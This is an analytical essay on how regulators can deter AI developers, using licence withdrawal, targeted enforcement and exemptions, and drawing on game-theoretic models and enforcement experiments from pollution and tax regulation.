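Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argues that regulators can rely on persuasion if they have lesser powers as well as severe ones. A regulator whose only power is to close a television station can hardly use it over a minor breach, and the station knows that. Withdrawing licences for minor breaches would also weaken marginal deterrence, which Polinsky and Shavell discuss. If a developer would lose its licence for reporting a minor fault late, it has no further penalty to fear for hiding a serious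 one.

American officials had few intermediate steps available in June 2026, and they went from a demand to a complete withdrawal in one afternoon.

Officials will almost never withdraw a licence, which is the obvious objection to making withdrawal the most severe sanction. But rare use doesn't prove that the threat is weak, because a threat that always worked would never have to be carried out. Withdrawals would also be rare if every firm knew the regulator was bluffing, so counting them can't show whether the threat works. The better test is what the regulator does when it finds a serious fault and the firm refuses to fix it.

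Others doubt that a severe final penalty makes persuasion work better. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research that peaceful resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and rejects as a general theory the idea of a gentle regulator with overwhelming force. Armed struggle is very different from licensing, so this is weak evidence about AI companies. But it suggests that a penalty can provoke resistance when people consider it illegitimate, and a regulator should weigh that risk before using its strongest power.

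### Making withdrawal easier to carry out

Officials who are afraid to use a penalty can make it smaller. With p at 0.5 and safeguards costing $40 million, a short suspension that officials would order 80% of the time needs to cost the firm only $100 million to make it comply. The suspension must last long enough to hurt the firm but end before customers suffer serious harm. It must also give the firm time to fix the fault, and Waymo's first pause in freeway rides was evidently too short for that.

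Officials can also withdraw one model and leave the rest on sale. Suppose this would cost the large firm in the table $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and that its customers could fall back on an older model, so the total cost to others would drop to $400 million. If the most that officials could gain were $4 billion, q would be 0.9. The firm's expected loss would rise from $25 million to $450 million, although the penalty would be a fifth as large. The June order took this approach, naming two models and leaving Anthropic's older ones alone. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* called export controls a "blunt tool", which is partly fair because the order cut off users who posed no danger.

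Conditional restoration, in which the regulator states what the firm must do to get its permission back, makes withdrawal easier to order because the firm can end the harm to customers by complying. It also gives the firm a financial reason to comply quickly. If Alder loses $20 million for each day its chatbot is unavailable, a $40 million fix pays for itself if it shortens the withdrawal by two days. But the firm may do whatever gets the product back soonest. Replika's deficient age checks show why officials need to test a fix before restoring the licence, or restore it in stages.

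Arranging in advance for customers to switch providers can make the threat of withdrawal believable without reducing the penalty. In the table, the large firm's customers would lose $3.8 billion from a withdrawal. If preparation reduced this to $1.3 billion, q would rise from 0.01 to 0.51, and the firm's expected loss would rise from $25 million to $1.275 billion. The firm has reason to oppose such preparation because its customers' dependence protects it from withdrawal.

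Europe has some of the necessary rules. According to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, and a separate law requires financial firms to have tested plans for leaving their technology suppliers. Britain has a regime for suppliers whose failure could endanger the financial system, and *The AI Resilience Gap* expects it to cover major AI companies. Officials would then know more about which firms depend on those companies, but they might also confirm to a company that it is too important to stop, unless they also require its customers to prepare.

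Switching between AI models can be difficult even with a plan. A customer that exports its data does not get the model, and the replacement may behave differently enough to need fresh testing. A hospital, for example, would have to test a new system before trusting it to help read X-rays. Other suppliers also need spare computing capacity to take on new customers.

Public money can help. When the British cloud company UKCloud went into liquidation in October 2022, the government provided £20 million to keep its services running while customers left. All of them had moved by February 2023, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services.

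UKCloud's customers had about four months to move, whereas Anthropic's had a few hours. A regulator facing an urgent danger can't always allow months, but on the first day it can exempt the services that need longest to switch. Commerce took two weeks to do this.

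## Theory: how punishing one firm affects the others

The export order of June 2026 took nothing away from OpenAI or Google, so it could change their conduct only through what they learned from it and the customers they gained because of it.

### What a peer firm can learn

When a regulator suspends Alder's chatbot, Alder's competitor Birch can draw at least three conclusions. The safety standard may be stricter than Birch thought, so Birch may need better safeguards even if it already has some. The regulator may be more willing to use its power than Birch thought, which matters if Birch has been ignoring a rule it knows about. Or officials may simply dislike Alder, in which case Birch learns very little about its own risk.

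A published reason helps Birch choose between these explanations, as the nuclear regulator's notice about Peach Bottom helped other plant owners. But officials can use a real fault as a pretext, so Birch also has to ask whether they would have acted against a firm they liked for the same fault.

Suppose Birch has no safeguards, and adding them would cost $150 million. The regulator has a 50% chance of noticing, and losing its licence would cost Birch $1 billion. Birch doesn't know whether the regulator is resolute or timid. When a resolute regulator finds a firm without safeguards, it withdraws the firm's licence 80% of the time. A timid one does so 5% of the time. Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator is resolute, so it estimates the chance of withdrawal after detection at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%. Its expected loss is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million.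 This is less than the cost of the safeguards, so Birch doesn't add them.

The regulator then finds that Alder has no safeguards either and withdraws its licence. To update its belief about the regulator using Bayes' rule, Birch should compare how likely a resolute regulator and a timid one each were to do this. If officials exempt all firms that pass a published safety test and no others, a resolute regulator was 16 times as likely as a timid one to withdraw the licence. If officials instead exempt the firms they favour, and Alder has quarrelled with them, even a timid regulator might withdraw it 70% of the time, because it would welcome an excuse to punish Alder. Birch is neither a friend nor an enemy of the government.

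| | Exemptions follow published criteria | Exemptions follow favour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a resolute regulator would act against Alder | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance that a timid regulator would | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Birch's belief that the regulator is resolute, before | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same belief, after | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Birch's own chance of withdrawal after detection, before | 0.20 | 0.20 |
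| The same chance, after | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Birch's expected loss, before | $100 million | $100 million |
| The same loss, after | $325 million | $108 million |

If the regulator follows published criteria when it withdraws licences, Birch now expects to lose more than the safeguards cost, so it installs them. If the regulator decides by favour, Birch still doesn't install them, but it may become more polite to officials because that costs much less.

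If officials punish Alder and then spare Birch, they can leave Birch less deterred than it was before they did anything. Suppose that, in the case of favour, they discover that Birch has no safeguards and do nothing. A timid regulator would do nothing 95% of the time and a resolute one 20% of the time. Birch's estimate of its chance of losing its licence therefore falls to 9%, and its expected loss on its next release falls to $46 million.

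OpenAI had evidence for both readings in June 2026, because officials had quarrelled with Anthropic but then also restricted GPT-5.6. In older industries, other firms do seem to revise their opinion of the regulator. Shimshack and Ward (2005) attribute the effect of water-pollution fines on other plants in the same state to the regulator's "enhanced reputation".

### Harrington's two groups

Even an impartial regulator has to choose which firms to pursue when it has few inspectors. Garvie and Keeler found that it will usually do best to spend more on pursuing the firms that find it most expensive to cut pollution. Other economists have argued that a regulator can get more compliance by concentrating on some firms than by treating them all alike.

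The economist Winston Harrington wanted to explain why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules that officials seldom enforced. Connecticut knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and the average penalty was $221, according to Heyes's *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000).

In Harrington's 1988 model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. A firm in the first group that breaks the rule pays nothing, but the regulator moves it to the second group. The regulator inspects firms in the second group more often and fines them the legal maximum for a violation. A firm can return to the first group only after an inspector finds it complying.

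Suppose compliance costs a firm $12 million a year and the largest possible fine is $10 million. Even if the regulator caught and fined every violation, the firm would save money by breaking the rule every year. Now suppose the regulator inspects a firm in the first group with a 20% chance each year and a firm in the second with a 50% chance, and the firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Under a formula in Friesen (2001), *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, a firm in the second group will pay up to about $13 million to comply. Of this, $5 million is the expected fine and $8 million is the value of a chance to return to the first group. The firm therefore complies whenever it is in the second group, which is about 29% of the time, and never pays a fine.

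For frontier AI, 29% would be a poor result. Friesen points out that targeting offers no advantage to a regulator that wants full compliance, because a firm that always complies has no reason to fear the second group. A regulator might accept partial compliance from a factory whose pollution does a little harm each day, but not from an AI developer, when a single unprotected model could cause a disaster.

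The model also assumes that firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that the model's results may not hold without those assumptions. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found that people in a laboratory test changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts.

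Friesen found that the regulator could make fewer inspections if it moved firms into the second group at random and released only those it found complying. Random selection would also help an AI regulator because nobody could attribute its choice to a grudge. But the scheme works only when the regulator wants a modest rate of compliance and compliance is not too expensive.

*The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes sorting firms by whether they have adopted cleaner technology as well as by their record, and finds that this increases deterrence. An AI regulator could similarly inspect developers less often once they had installed a specified safeguard, so every developer would know how to earn fewer inspections.

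Regulators can also use forbearance as a bargain, overlooking one fault if the firm fixes another. Heyes describes a model of this that he and Neil Rickman published in *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox*. Suppose a firm has two faults, each costing $15 million to fix, and the largest penalty for each is $10 million. If the regulator punishes both, the firm pays $20 million in penalties and fixes neither. If the regulator offers the bargain, the firm spends $15 million and fixes one. The same offer would do harm if each fault cost only $5 million to fix, because the firm would otherwise fix both.

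Birch may hear that officials overlooked a fault without hearing what they got in return. It would then probably mistake the bargain for a favour and revise its expected penalty downwards. A regulator can avoid this by publishing the terms of such deals.

### Punishing in a known order

*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) considers authorities that cannot punish everyone who breaks a rule. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) illustrates the argument with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both men break the rule, each has an even chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50. That is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both break the rule, and the authorities have to punish one of them every round.

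Now the authorities announce that if both men offend, they will punish Al. Al obeys, because he would otherwise certainly pay $15. This leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he obeys too. Nobody offends and the authorities punish nobody, even though their capacity hasn't increased. In theory they can do the same with a ranked list of any number of people, since nobody wants to be the first offender on it.

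In practice, authorities would concentrate on a few offenders until they complied, then use the freed capacity to pursue the next few. Kleiman and Kilmer found that concentrated penalties can move a group from widespread offending to widespread compliance with less punishment than random enforcement requires, especially if warnings come first.

The argument assumes that the authorities notice every offence and always carry out the penalty. Most importantly, it assumes that each person knows what would put him next in line for punishment. If the authorities kept the order secret, Al and Bob would again have to guess, at even odds, which of them came first, and both would offend.

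Favouritism does more damage than secrecy. If an official will always protect Bob, he offends no matter what Al does. If the authorities intend to punish Al even when he obeys, Al saves $10 by offending. Punishing Al uses up the round's only penalty, so Bob can offend safely even without an official's protection.

AI regulators face a different constraint, because they can write to two developers almost as easily as to one but may not be able to do without both products. While Alder's chatbot is offline, its customers depend on Birch's. Suspending that too would leave them with no substitute, so Birch would have least to fear just after officials had shown they were willing to punish Alder. Announcing the sequence of suspensions in advance would help if Birch knew that its turn would come once Alder was back on sale.

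Acting before launch avoids some of this problem, because nobody yet depends on the product. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) similarly conclude in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that enforcement against an illegal market has more effect before the market has grown.

### Customers who move to a rival

Suppose Alder's chatbot earns $20 million a day and officials suspend it for 19 days, the same length of time that Fable 5 was offline. If half of the lost revenue goes to Birch, Birch gains $190 million, which is more than its safeguards would cost.

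The effect of Alder's suspension on safety depends on why Birch is still allowed to sell its product. If officials let only firms with safeguards stay on the market, Birch has to install them to be sure of getting the money from Alder's customers, so the suspension gives it another reason to be safe. If officials exempted Birch as a favour, it gets that money with or without safeguards. The suspension would then reward speed, because Birch would gain most by having a product and enough computing capacity ready when Alder's customers arrive, and could lose many of them if it spent an extra month on testing.

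Birch also has a reason to report Alder's faults, which could help a regulator with few inspectors. But firms may compete to shift blame. Heyes describes a model by Nowell and Shogren in which several polluters contribute to the same damage and each spends money disputing its share. The polluters all spend too much on the dispute and dump more waste illegally. AI companies could have similar disputes when one firm's model causes harm inside another firm's product.

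The punished firm returns to the market behind its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a laboratory race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Alder could therefore return with the safeguard officials demanded but cut back on precautions they had not asked about.

A rival can gain from unequal rules even if officials never withdraw a licence. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) model an established AI company and a newcomer. Each company divides its training data between making its model useful and making it safe, and builds the most useful model it can within its own limit on safety violations. The established company has the stricter limit, because officials and the public watch it more closely.

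Safety and usefulness partly conflict, so the established company has to give up some usefulness. The newcomer can therefore match it with a finite amount of data, even if the established company has an infinite amount. Over a middle range, using a rate estimated from real language models, if the established company's data grows 16-fold, the amount the newcomer needs grows only about eightfold. The newcomer needs more data if the two limits are closer together.

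Jagadeesan and colleagues present this mainly as good news for competition. It also means that customers may prefer the less safe product because it is more useful. But their model fixes the two limits at the start, so it can't show how a company reacts when officials punish its rival.

### Models of races and regulators

No model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to examine a regulator that punishes one AI developer and exempts a rival with the same fault. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, still lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research. Existing models cover parts of the problem, and many use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is earning more instead of working out the best strategy in advance.

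*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. In each round, a developer chooses to work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and faster. The two share a small profit each round according to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

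If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the result depends on the risk of disaster:

- Above about 78%, developers learn to work safely.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more in total by working safely, but the race leads them to work unsafely.
- Below 33%, they work unsafely and earn more in total by doing so.

A regulator can punish unsafe developers by slowing them down. Punishing all of them helps when the risk is moderate, but Han and colleagues count it as over-regulation when the risk is low. They propose letting developers promise each other to work safely and punishing only those who break the promise. In their simulations, this improves safety at moderate risk more than punishment alone does, and it avoids over-regulating low-risk work.

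The model judges over-regulation by the developers' total earnings and leaves out harm to the public, so a 30% risk of disaster can count as worth taking. Anthropic could also be punished for breaking its promises to the Commerce Department, but it made them while its products were off the market, whereas developers in the model are free to refuse.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators that the government licenses to check AI companies. A regulator first decides whether to pay for good detection methods. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to work safely. As in the other race, unsafe work is faster and risks disaster, but a regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down.

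In these payoffs, a company can gain when its rival is punished, much as exempt rivals do. If both companies are unsafe and the regulator catches only one, the other takes the prize, so they both lose it only if the regulator catches both. With a 50% chance of catching each, that happens a quarter of the time. Catching half of all unsafe companies therefore reduces the expected reward for working unsafely by only 25% when the rival is also unsafe. A safe company can beat an unsafe one only if the regulator catches the unsafe one.

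Bova and colleagues' main result is that paying regulators all the time, unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have found, works better than paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Under a bounty system, good regulators deter unsafe work and then have nobody to catch. They lose their income and stop paying for good methods, and the companies become unsafe again. By the same logic, a government that judged its AI regulator by the number of products the regulator withdrew would discourage it from deterring unsafe work.

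### Models of trust and supply chains

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users to the game. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. Users benefit from safe systems and may be harmed by unsafe ones. Developers earn money when users adopt their systems, but making a system safe costs them extra, and they suffer a penalty if an enforcing regulator finds their system unsafe.

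Developers do better by being safe only if the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who trust AI and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. If 80% of users trust AI and half of the regulators enforce, the penalty has to be more than 2.5 times that cost. In the basic version of the model, though, no penalty is large enough, because regulators learn not to enforce. Enforcement costs them money, and they receive the same funding whether they enforce or not.

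Alalawi and colleagues consider two remedies. The first, rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers, produces some safe development if AI is not too risky for users. It resembles the bounty that Bova and colleagues reject and has the same weakness, that the reward disappears once every developer is safe. The second is for users to refuse to adopt AI when regulators have a bad reputation. This works if enforcement is cheap enough, but users need to know how well regulators are doing, which is difficult when officials keep their testing framework secret.

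Later papers extend this game. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the three roles, which is weak evidence about how companies behave. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developers repeatedly and show trust by checking them less. If checking is expensive, developers can shift more and more risk onto users. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) finds that regulators tend towards inaction as regulating becomes more expensive, and act more when inaction would damage their reputation.

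*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) comes closest to covering the case where a regulator publishes its criteria. In the paper, the regulator offers a menu of licences and charges a fee to enter the market, to make compliance the profitable choice without excluding anyone by force. But if the regulator's requirements are inconsistent, a developer can get around them by combining different kinds of evidence, and a regulator that tries to stop this will refuse a licence to a developer that complies. Badly drafted criteria could therefore lead officials to treat firms unfairly even when they favour no one.

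An exemption can also affect companies that work together. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The two companies then agree how to share revenue, and the developer invests in safety before the specialist adds to it. Safer products earn more, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

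Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 2 of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the finished product has a safety level of 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.75. If the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to 0.9 and exempts the developer, the developer stops investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway and still makes a small profit. Safety falls to 0.9, the developer's profit rises to 0.9 and the specialist's falls to 0.09.

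If the regulator instead requires a safety level of 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 in the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns 0.84. Both earn more under the stricter rules because each can count on the other to invest.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In Tsoy's analysis, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing specialists. The developer invests in safety and negotiates a fee with each specialist. The specialists then invest in safety themselves and decide how much to sell. Accidents cost the specialists money, so they will pay more for a safer model. A minimum standard for either the developer or the specialists never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

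Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The risk of backfiring therefore depends on details that a regulator may not know. Tsoy's result applies to ordinary errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, not to catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes identical specialists and perfect enforcement, so the result can't show what a specialist would do if it expected officials to spare it and punish its competitors.

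## Experiments on targeted enforcement

In theory, a regulator that can punish only one firm at a time can still change a whole industry, as long as each firm knows how to avoid being next. Economists have tested this idea on volunteers in laboratories, and related ideas on factories in India and businesses in the United States. An experimenter can isolate the effect of stricter enforcement by choosing at random who faces it, which nobody could do in the case of OpenAI in June 2026.

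### Punishing only the worst offender

Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, put 192 people into groups of four. In each round, every member received five tokens. Keeping a token earned that person $3, while paying it into a common fund earned each of the four members $2. Each person therefore gained $1 by keeping a token instead of giving it, but each earned only $15 if everyone kept all their tokens, compared with $40 if everyone gave them all. American nuclear companies were in a similar position after Three Mile Island, since each paid for its own precautions but benefited from everyone else's.

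In some groups, a computer fined the lowest contributor at the end of each round. The fine equalled the difference between that person's earnings and the second-lowest contributor's, plus $3. If people tied for lowest, they all paid. If all four members gave the same amount, each paid $3, unless they had given all their tokens, in which case nobody paid.

Forty-eight participants played ten rounds without the fine and then ten rounds with it. Their average contribution rose from 1.56 tokens to 4.57, and their average earnings, after fines, rose from $23.82 to $37.28. Contributions had been falling over the first ten rounds and rose as soon as the fine was introduced, so practice is unlikely to explain the increase.

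An example shows why a fine on one person affects all four. Suppose the members give 0, 2, 3 and 4 tokens, and the fund pays each of them $18. The person who gave nothing has $33 before the fine, $6 more than the second-lowest contributor. The fine is therefore $9, which leaves $24. If that person had given three tokens instead, they would have had $30, and the member who gave two would have been the lowest contributor. That member then has the same reason to give more, and this continues until everyone gives five.

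Andreoni and Gee compare the rule to a police officer who stops only the fastest car, which gives every speeding driver a reason to slow down. Kleiman's example of Al and Bob works in much the same way, except that the authorities announce whom they will punish first. Under Andreoni and Gee's rule, the order depends only on conduct.

Other groups could each pay $2 to have the fine in place. They did so 85% of the time and then gave an average of 4.74 tokens, compared with 0.71 when they didn't pay. The groups that paid may have been more cooperative to begin with, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the first. It still suggests that people will accept a penalty that could fall on them if they know the rule and expect it to restrain everyone else. AI executives who praised Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry body may have had a similar motive.

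Other groups had no computer to fine people, but members could pay to fine each other. They gave almost as much, 4.11 tokens on average, but the fines and the cost of imposing them came to $5.86 per person per round, compared with $1.35 in the groups that could pay for the computer. An industry that polices itself might therefore reach a similar standard to one with a regulator, but spend more on fines and enforcement.

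The size of the fine matters too. Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2019), in *Firing the Right Bullets*, repeated the experiment with 21 possible contributions instead of six and varied both the extra amount for coming last alone and the charge when everyone tied below the maximum. They found that an enforcer could reduce the fine somewhat and still have it work. However, when they removed the extra amount, so that the lowest contributor lost only the advantage over the next person, contributions declined over time regardless of the charge for a tie, which contradicted their theory. A regulator that only takes back what a firm saved by skipping a safeguard should therefore not expect much deterrence.

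In all these experiments, participants could be certain that the computer would carry out the penalty. Alliances and grudges could not affect its decisions, and a fine did not harm the rest of the group. The experiments therefore test how people respond to a credible threat, but not whether a threat would be credible if the worst offender were a company that hospitals relied on. Andreoni and Gee warn that a human enforcer might abuse the power to punish.

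### When the regulator ranks firms wrongly

The computer knew exactly how much everyone had given. A regulator comparing two chatbots' safeguards would sometimes put the wrong one last.

Suppose three members give all five tokens and the fourth is thinking of giving four. Keeping the token would earn an extra $1, but the fine for coming last would be $6. If the computer makes mistakes, the fourth member might escape the fine after keeping a token, or might have to pay it after giving all five. Assume the fine is $6 either way. The member then earns more on average by giving the fifth token only if doing so lowers the chance of a fine by more than one-sixth, or about 17 percentage points. If the computer fined the member 60% of the time for keeping the token and 10% of the time by mistake, the 50-point difference would be more than enough. Keeping the token would earn more if the computer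 chose whom to fine at random, because the chance of a fine would be 25% in both cases.

An imperfect ranking can therefore still deter people if the penalty is large compared with what they save by offending, as licence withdrawal usually is. But large penalties also do more harm to firms punished by mistake, and people may react to mistakes in ways this arithmetic leaves out. Andreoni and Gee cite a 2010 experiment by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni in which participants received only an unreliable signal of what others in their group had given. Allowing them to punish each other on this evidence reduced both contributions and earnings, perhaps because some people who had given generously were fined anyway and saw no point in continuing.

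Permanent penalties make errors more serious. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a scheme, published by Joseph Greenberg in 1984, that sorts offenders into three groups, the last of which they can never leave. In theory this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the last group. An AI regulator that permanently revoked a licence after a fixed number of failed tests would have the same problem if safe models sometimes failed its tests.

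### Giving offenders a way back

Harrington's scheme avoids that problem by inspecting firms with a bad record more often, but it can return them to less frequent inspection if they comply. Cason and Gangadharan tested it on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student decided 61 times whether to comply with a rule. In the lenient group, the chance of an inspection was 20% and the fine for a violation was 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. Students caught violating the rule in the lenient group moved to the strict one. Students in the strict group who passed an inspection had either a 10% or a 90% chance of moving back.

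The expected fine in the strict group was 150, so a student who considered only the current round would have violated the rule whenever compliance cost more than that. The table shows how often students in that group did so.

| Cost of complying | Violations with a 10% chance of return | Violations with a 90% chance of return | What Harrington's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 18% | No violations in either case |
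| 200 | 49% | 37% | Always with a 10% chance, never with a 90% chance |
| 375 | 81% | 64% | Always in both cases |

When compliance cost 200 and the chance of return was 90%, students in the strict group complied in 63% of decisions, even though this cost more than the expected fine. For most students, the prospect of lighter supervision outweighed the extra cost. A better chance of return also reduced violations when compliance cost 375, although under the model it should have had no effect. The experimenters varied the order of the treatments and gave each one to nearly every student, so differences between students are unlikely to explain these results.

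An earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) produced similar figures. In the comparable treatment, participants complied 75% of the time in the strict group and 12% in the lenient one, compared with 63% and 11% in Cason and Gangadharan's. Clark and his co-authors also tested Friesen's alternative, which moves firms into the strict group at random. Friesen's version needed slightly fewer inspections, but Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection.

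These results support offering a punished AI developer a clear route back to normal supervision, but they also show that much misconduct remains. When complying cost more than the expected fine, students in the strict group broke the rule more than a third of the time, even in the most favourable case. This fell to 29% in later rounds as they gained experience.

Part of the problem was that students made mistakes, especially when mistakes cost them little. Cason and Gangadharan calculate that someone who gains almost nothing by complying will comply only about half the time. A regulator should therefore make compliance clearly cheaper than the expected penalty. An AI company with lawyers and accountants may calculate better than a student, but it has to guess the probabilities, which the students knew.

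Each student played alone against the inspection rule, so the experiment can show specific deterrence but not general deterrence. The students also could not suffer a lasting loss. Half earned less than $12.75, and all could keep playing after a fine, unlike Arthur Andersen, which had to stop auditing public companies after its conviction.

### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat can warn or fine a plant, cut off its water and electricity, or close it. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen set of plants.

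Plants given random inspections complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues suspected poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When it chose, the regulator concentrated on the plants it thought were dirtiest. The researchers estimate that these might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one.

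The regulator reserves closure and disconnection largely for the worst polluters, so extra inspections at ordinary plants make detection more likely, but a severe penalty remains unlikely. Suppose closure would cost a moderately dirty plant $1 million, cleaner equipment would cost $20,000, and the regulator closes only 2% of the such plants it catches. Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% would then raise the plant's expected loss from $6,000 to $12,000, which is still less than the cost of the equipment. For a very dirty plant that the regulator would close half the time, the same change would raise the expected loss from $150,000 to $300,000, which might make even expensive equipment worth buying.

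Another experiment in Gujarat fits this explanation. When private auditors began to report plants' pollution more accurately, the plants reduced water pollution more than air pollution, and the regulator was much more likely to punish violations of the water standards. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues used their results to simulate different inspection policies. They estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on their model of how plants and officials behave, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra inspections achieved little. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, but its choices were still much better than random ones, which suggests that a rough ranking of offenders can be worth using.

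Selecting AI companies for inspection at random would still protect them from officials with a grudge, but in Gujarat random selection would make each inspection about two-thirds less effective at reducing pollution. A regulator of frontier AI could mostly avoid this trade-off by inspecting every developer, since there are so few. The risk of favouritism would then come from deciding which faults justify withdrawing a licence.

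The experiment can't show how closing one plant affects its neighbours, because the researchers assigned inspections at random but left closure decisions to officials. Gujarat also has many factories, and closing one would usually disrupt far fewer people than withdrawing a leading AI model.

### Tax visits and shared accountants

Firms may also learn about enforcement from an adviser they share with the firm under scrutiny. Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), in *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, studied this with an experiment on American businesses at risk of failing to hand over the tax they withhold from employees' pay. The tax authority randomly assigned each firm to receive a visit from an officer, a letter, or no contact.

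In Boning and colleagues' analysis of 12,172 firms after one quarter, about 58% of those the authority had not contacted paid some tax. A visit raised that share by 12.7 percentage points and a letter raised it by 3.4. Visits therefore had almost four times the direct effect of letters, but letters may be better value because they cost much less. The researchers' summary on VoxEU describes both as cost-effective.

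Only the visits affected other firms. Boning and colleagues report that when an officer visited a firm, other clients of its tax preparer also paid slightly more tax. The preparer had probably seen what happened to the first client and warned the rest. The tax authority chose at random which firms to visit, so this is good evidence that general deterrence can spread through a shared adviser.

AI developers also share advisers, such as law firms and outside testing organisations. These advisers would add little by telling OpenAI that the government had acted against Anthropic, because that was already international news. They could help more by explaining what Anthropic had done wrong, if they knew. Competitors might hear of a private warning only through an adviser, though confidentiality would limit what the adviser could tell them.

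The visits also led subsidiaries of the visited firms to pay slightly less tax. The parent company may have used the subsidiaries' money to pay its own tax bill, or the group may have decided that the authority was busy elsewhere. Similarly, if officials complained about one of an AI developer's models, the developer could move safety staff to it from another model. A regulator that looked only at the model it had complained about would overestimate how much safer the company had become.

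A tax visit is much milder than licence withdrawal. Firms could satisfy the officer by paying money they already owed, and a visit did not stop them selling anything. The experiment also covered thousands of firms, so one firm's trouble would rarely have brought much new business to another. Anthropic's trouble, by contrast, may have brought much new business to OpenAI.

### Openly exempting some participants

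No experiment since 2020 appears to have openly exempted some participants from a penalty and then measured how the others behaved. Andreoni and Gee's game would be a good starting point for such an experiment, because small changes to its rules lead to very different predictions.

Suppose the experimenter announces that one of the four members will never pay a fine, and the computer ranks only the other three. The exempt member gives nothing. None of the others wants to come last of the three, so in theory they still give all their tokens. Each of them earns $30, twice what they would earn if nobody gave anything, while the exempt member earns $45. The exemption doesn't change the behaviour of members who care only about money, but those who resent it enough may stop giving even though they lose money by doing so. An experiment could measure how many do.

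If the computer ranks all four members but never fines the favoured one, that member gives nothing and always ranks last. The others can then avoid a fine by giving just one token each, and their earnings fall to $18.

The first version corresponds to an exemption and the second to forbearance that everyone has learned to expect. A regulator that punishes only the worst offender would therefore keep more influence over the other firms if it formally exempted a company it intends to spare and compared the rest with each other. The drawback is that an exempt company, unlike one that depends on forbearance, has no reason to be careful.

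The experiment would resemble the AI industry more closely if a few members were much larger than the others, an exempt member could win customers from a punished one, and a heavy enough fine removed a member from the game for good. The experimenter could also replace the computer with a person who had a reason to dislike one of the members, and see whether the others became more careful or only treated that person more politely.

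## Statistical studies and surveys of firms that saw another firm punished

Regulators seldom choose at random whom to punish, so violations may fall after a penalty for reasons unrelated to it. If one developer adds safeguards a month after officials suspend another's chatbot, it may fear the same treatment, or a large customer may have demanded safeguards from both companies. In industries with many firms and frequent penalties, economists have found ways to separate the effect of fear from that of shared causes such as the customer's demand.

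### Fines on paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each month the mills had to report how much organic waste and solid matter they released into the water. Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for exceeding the discharge limits.

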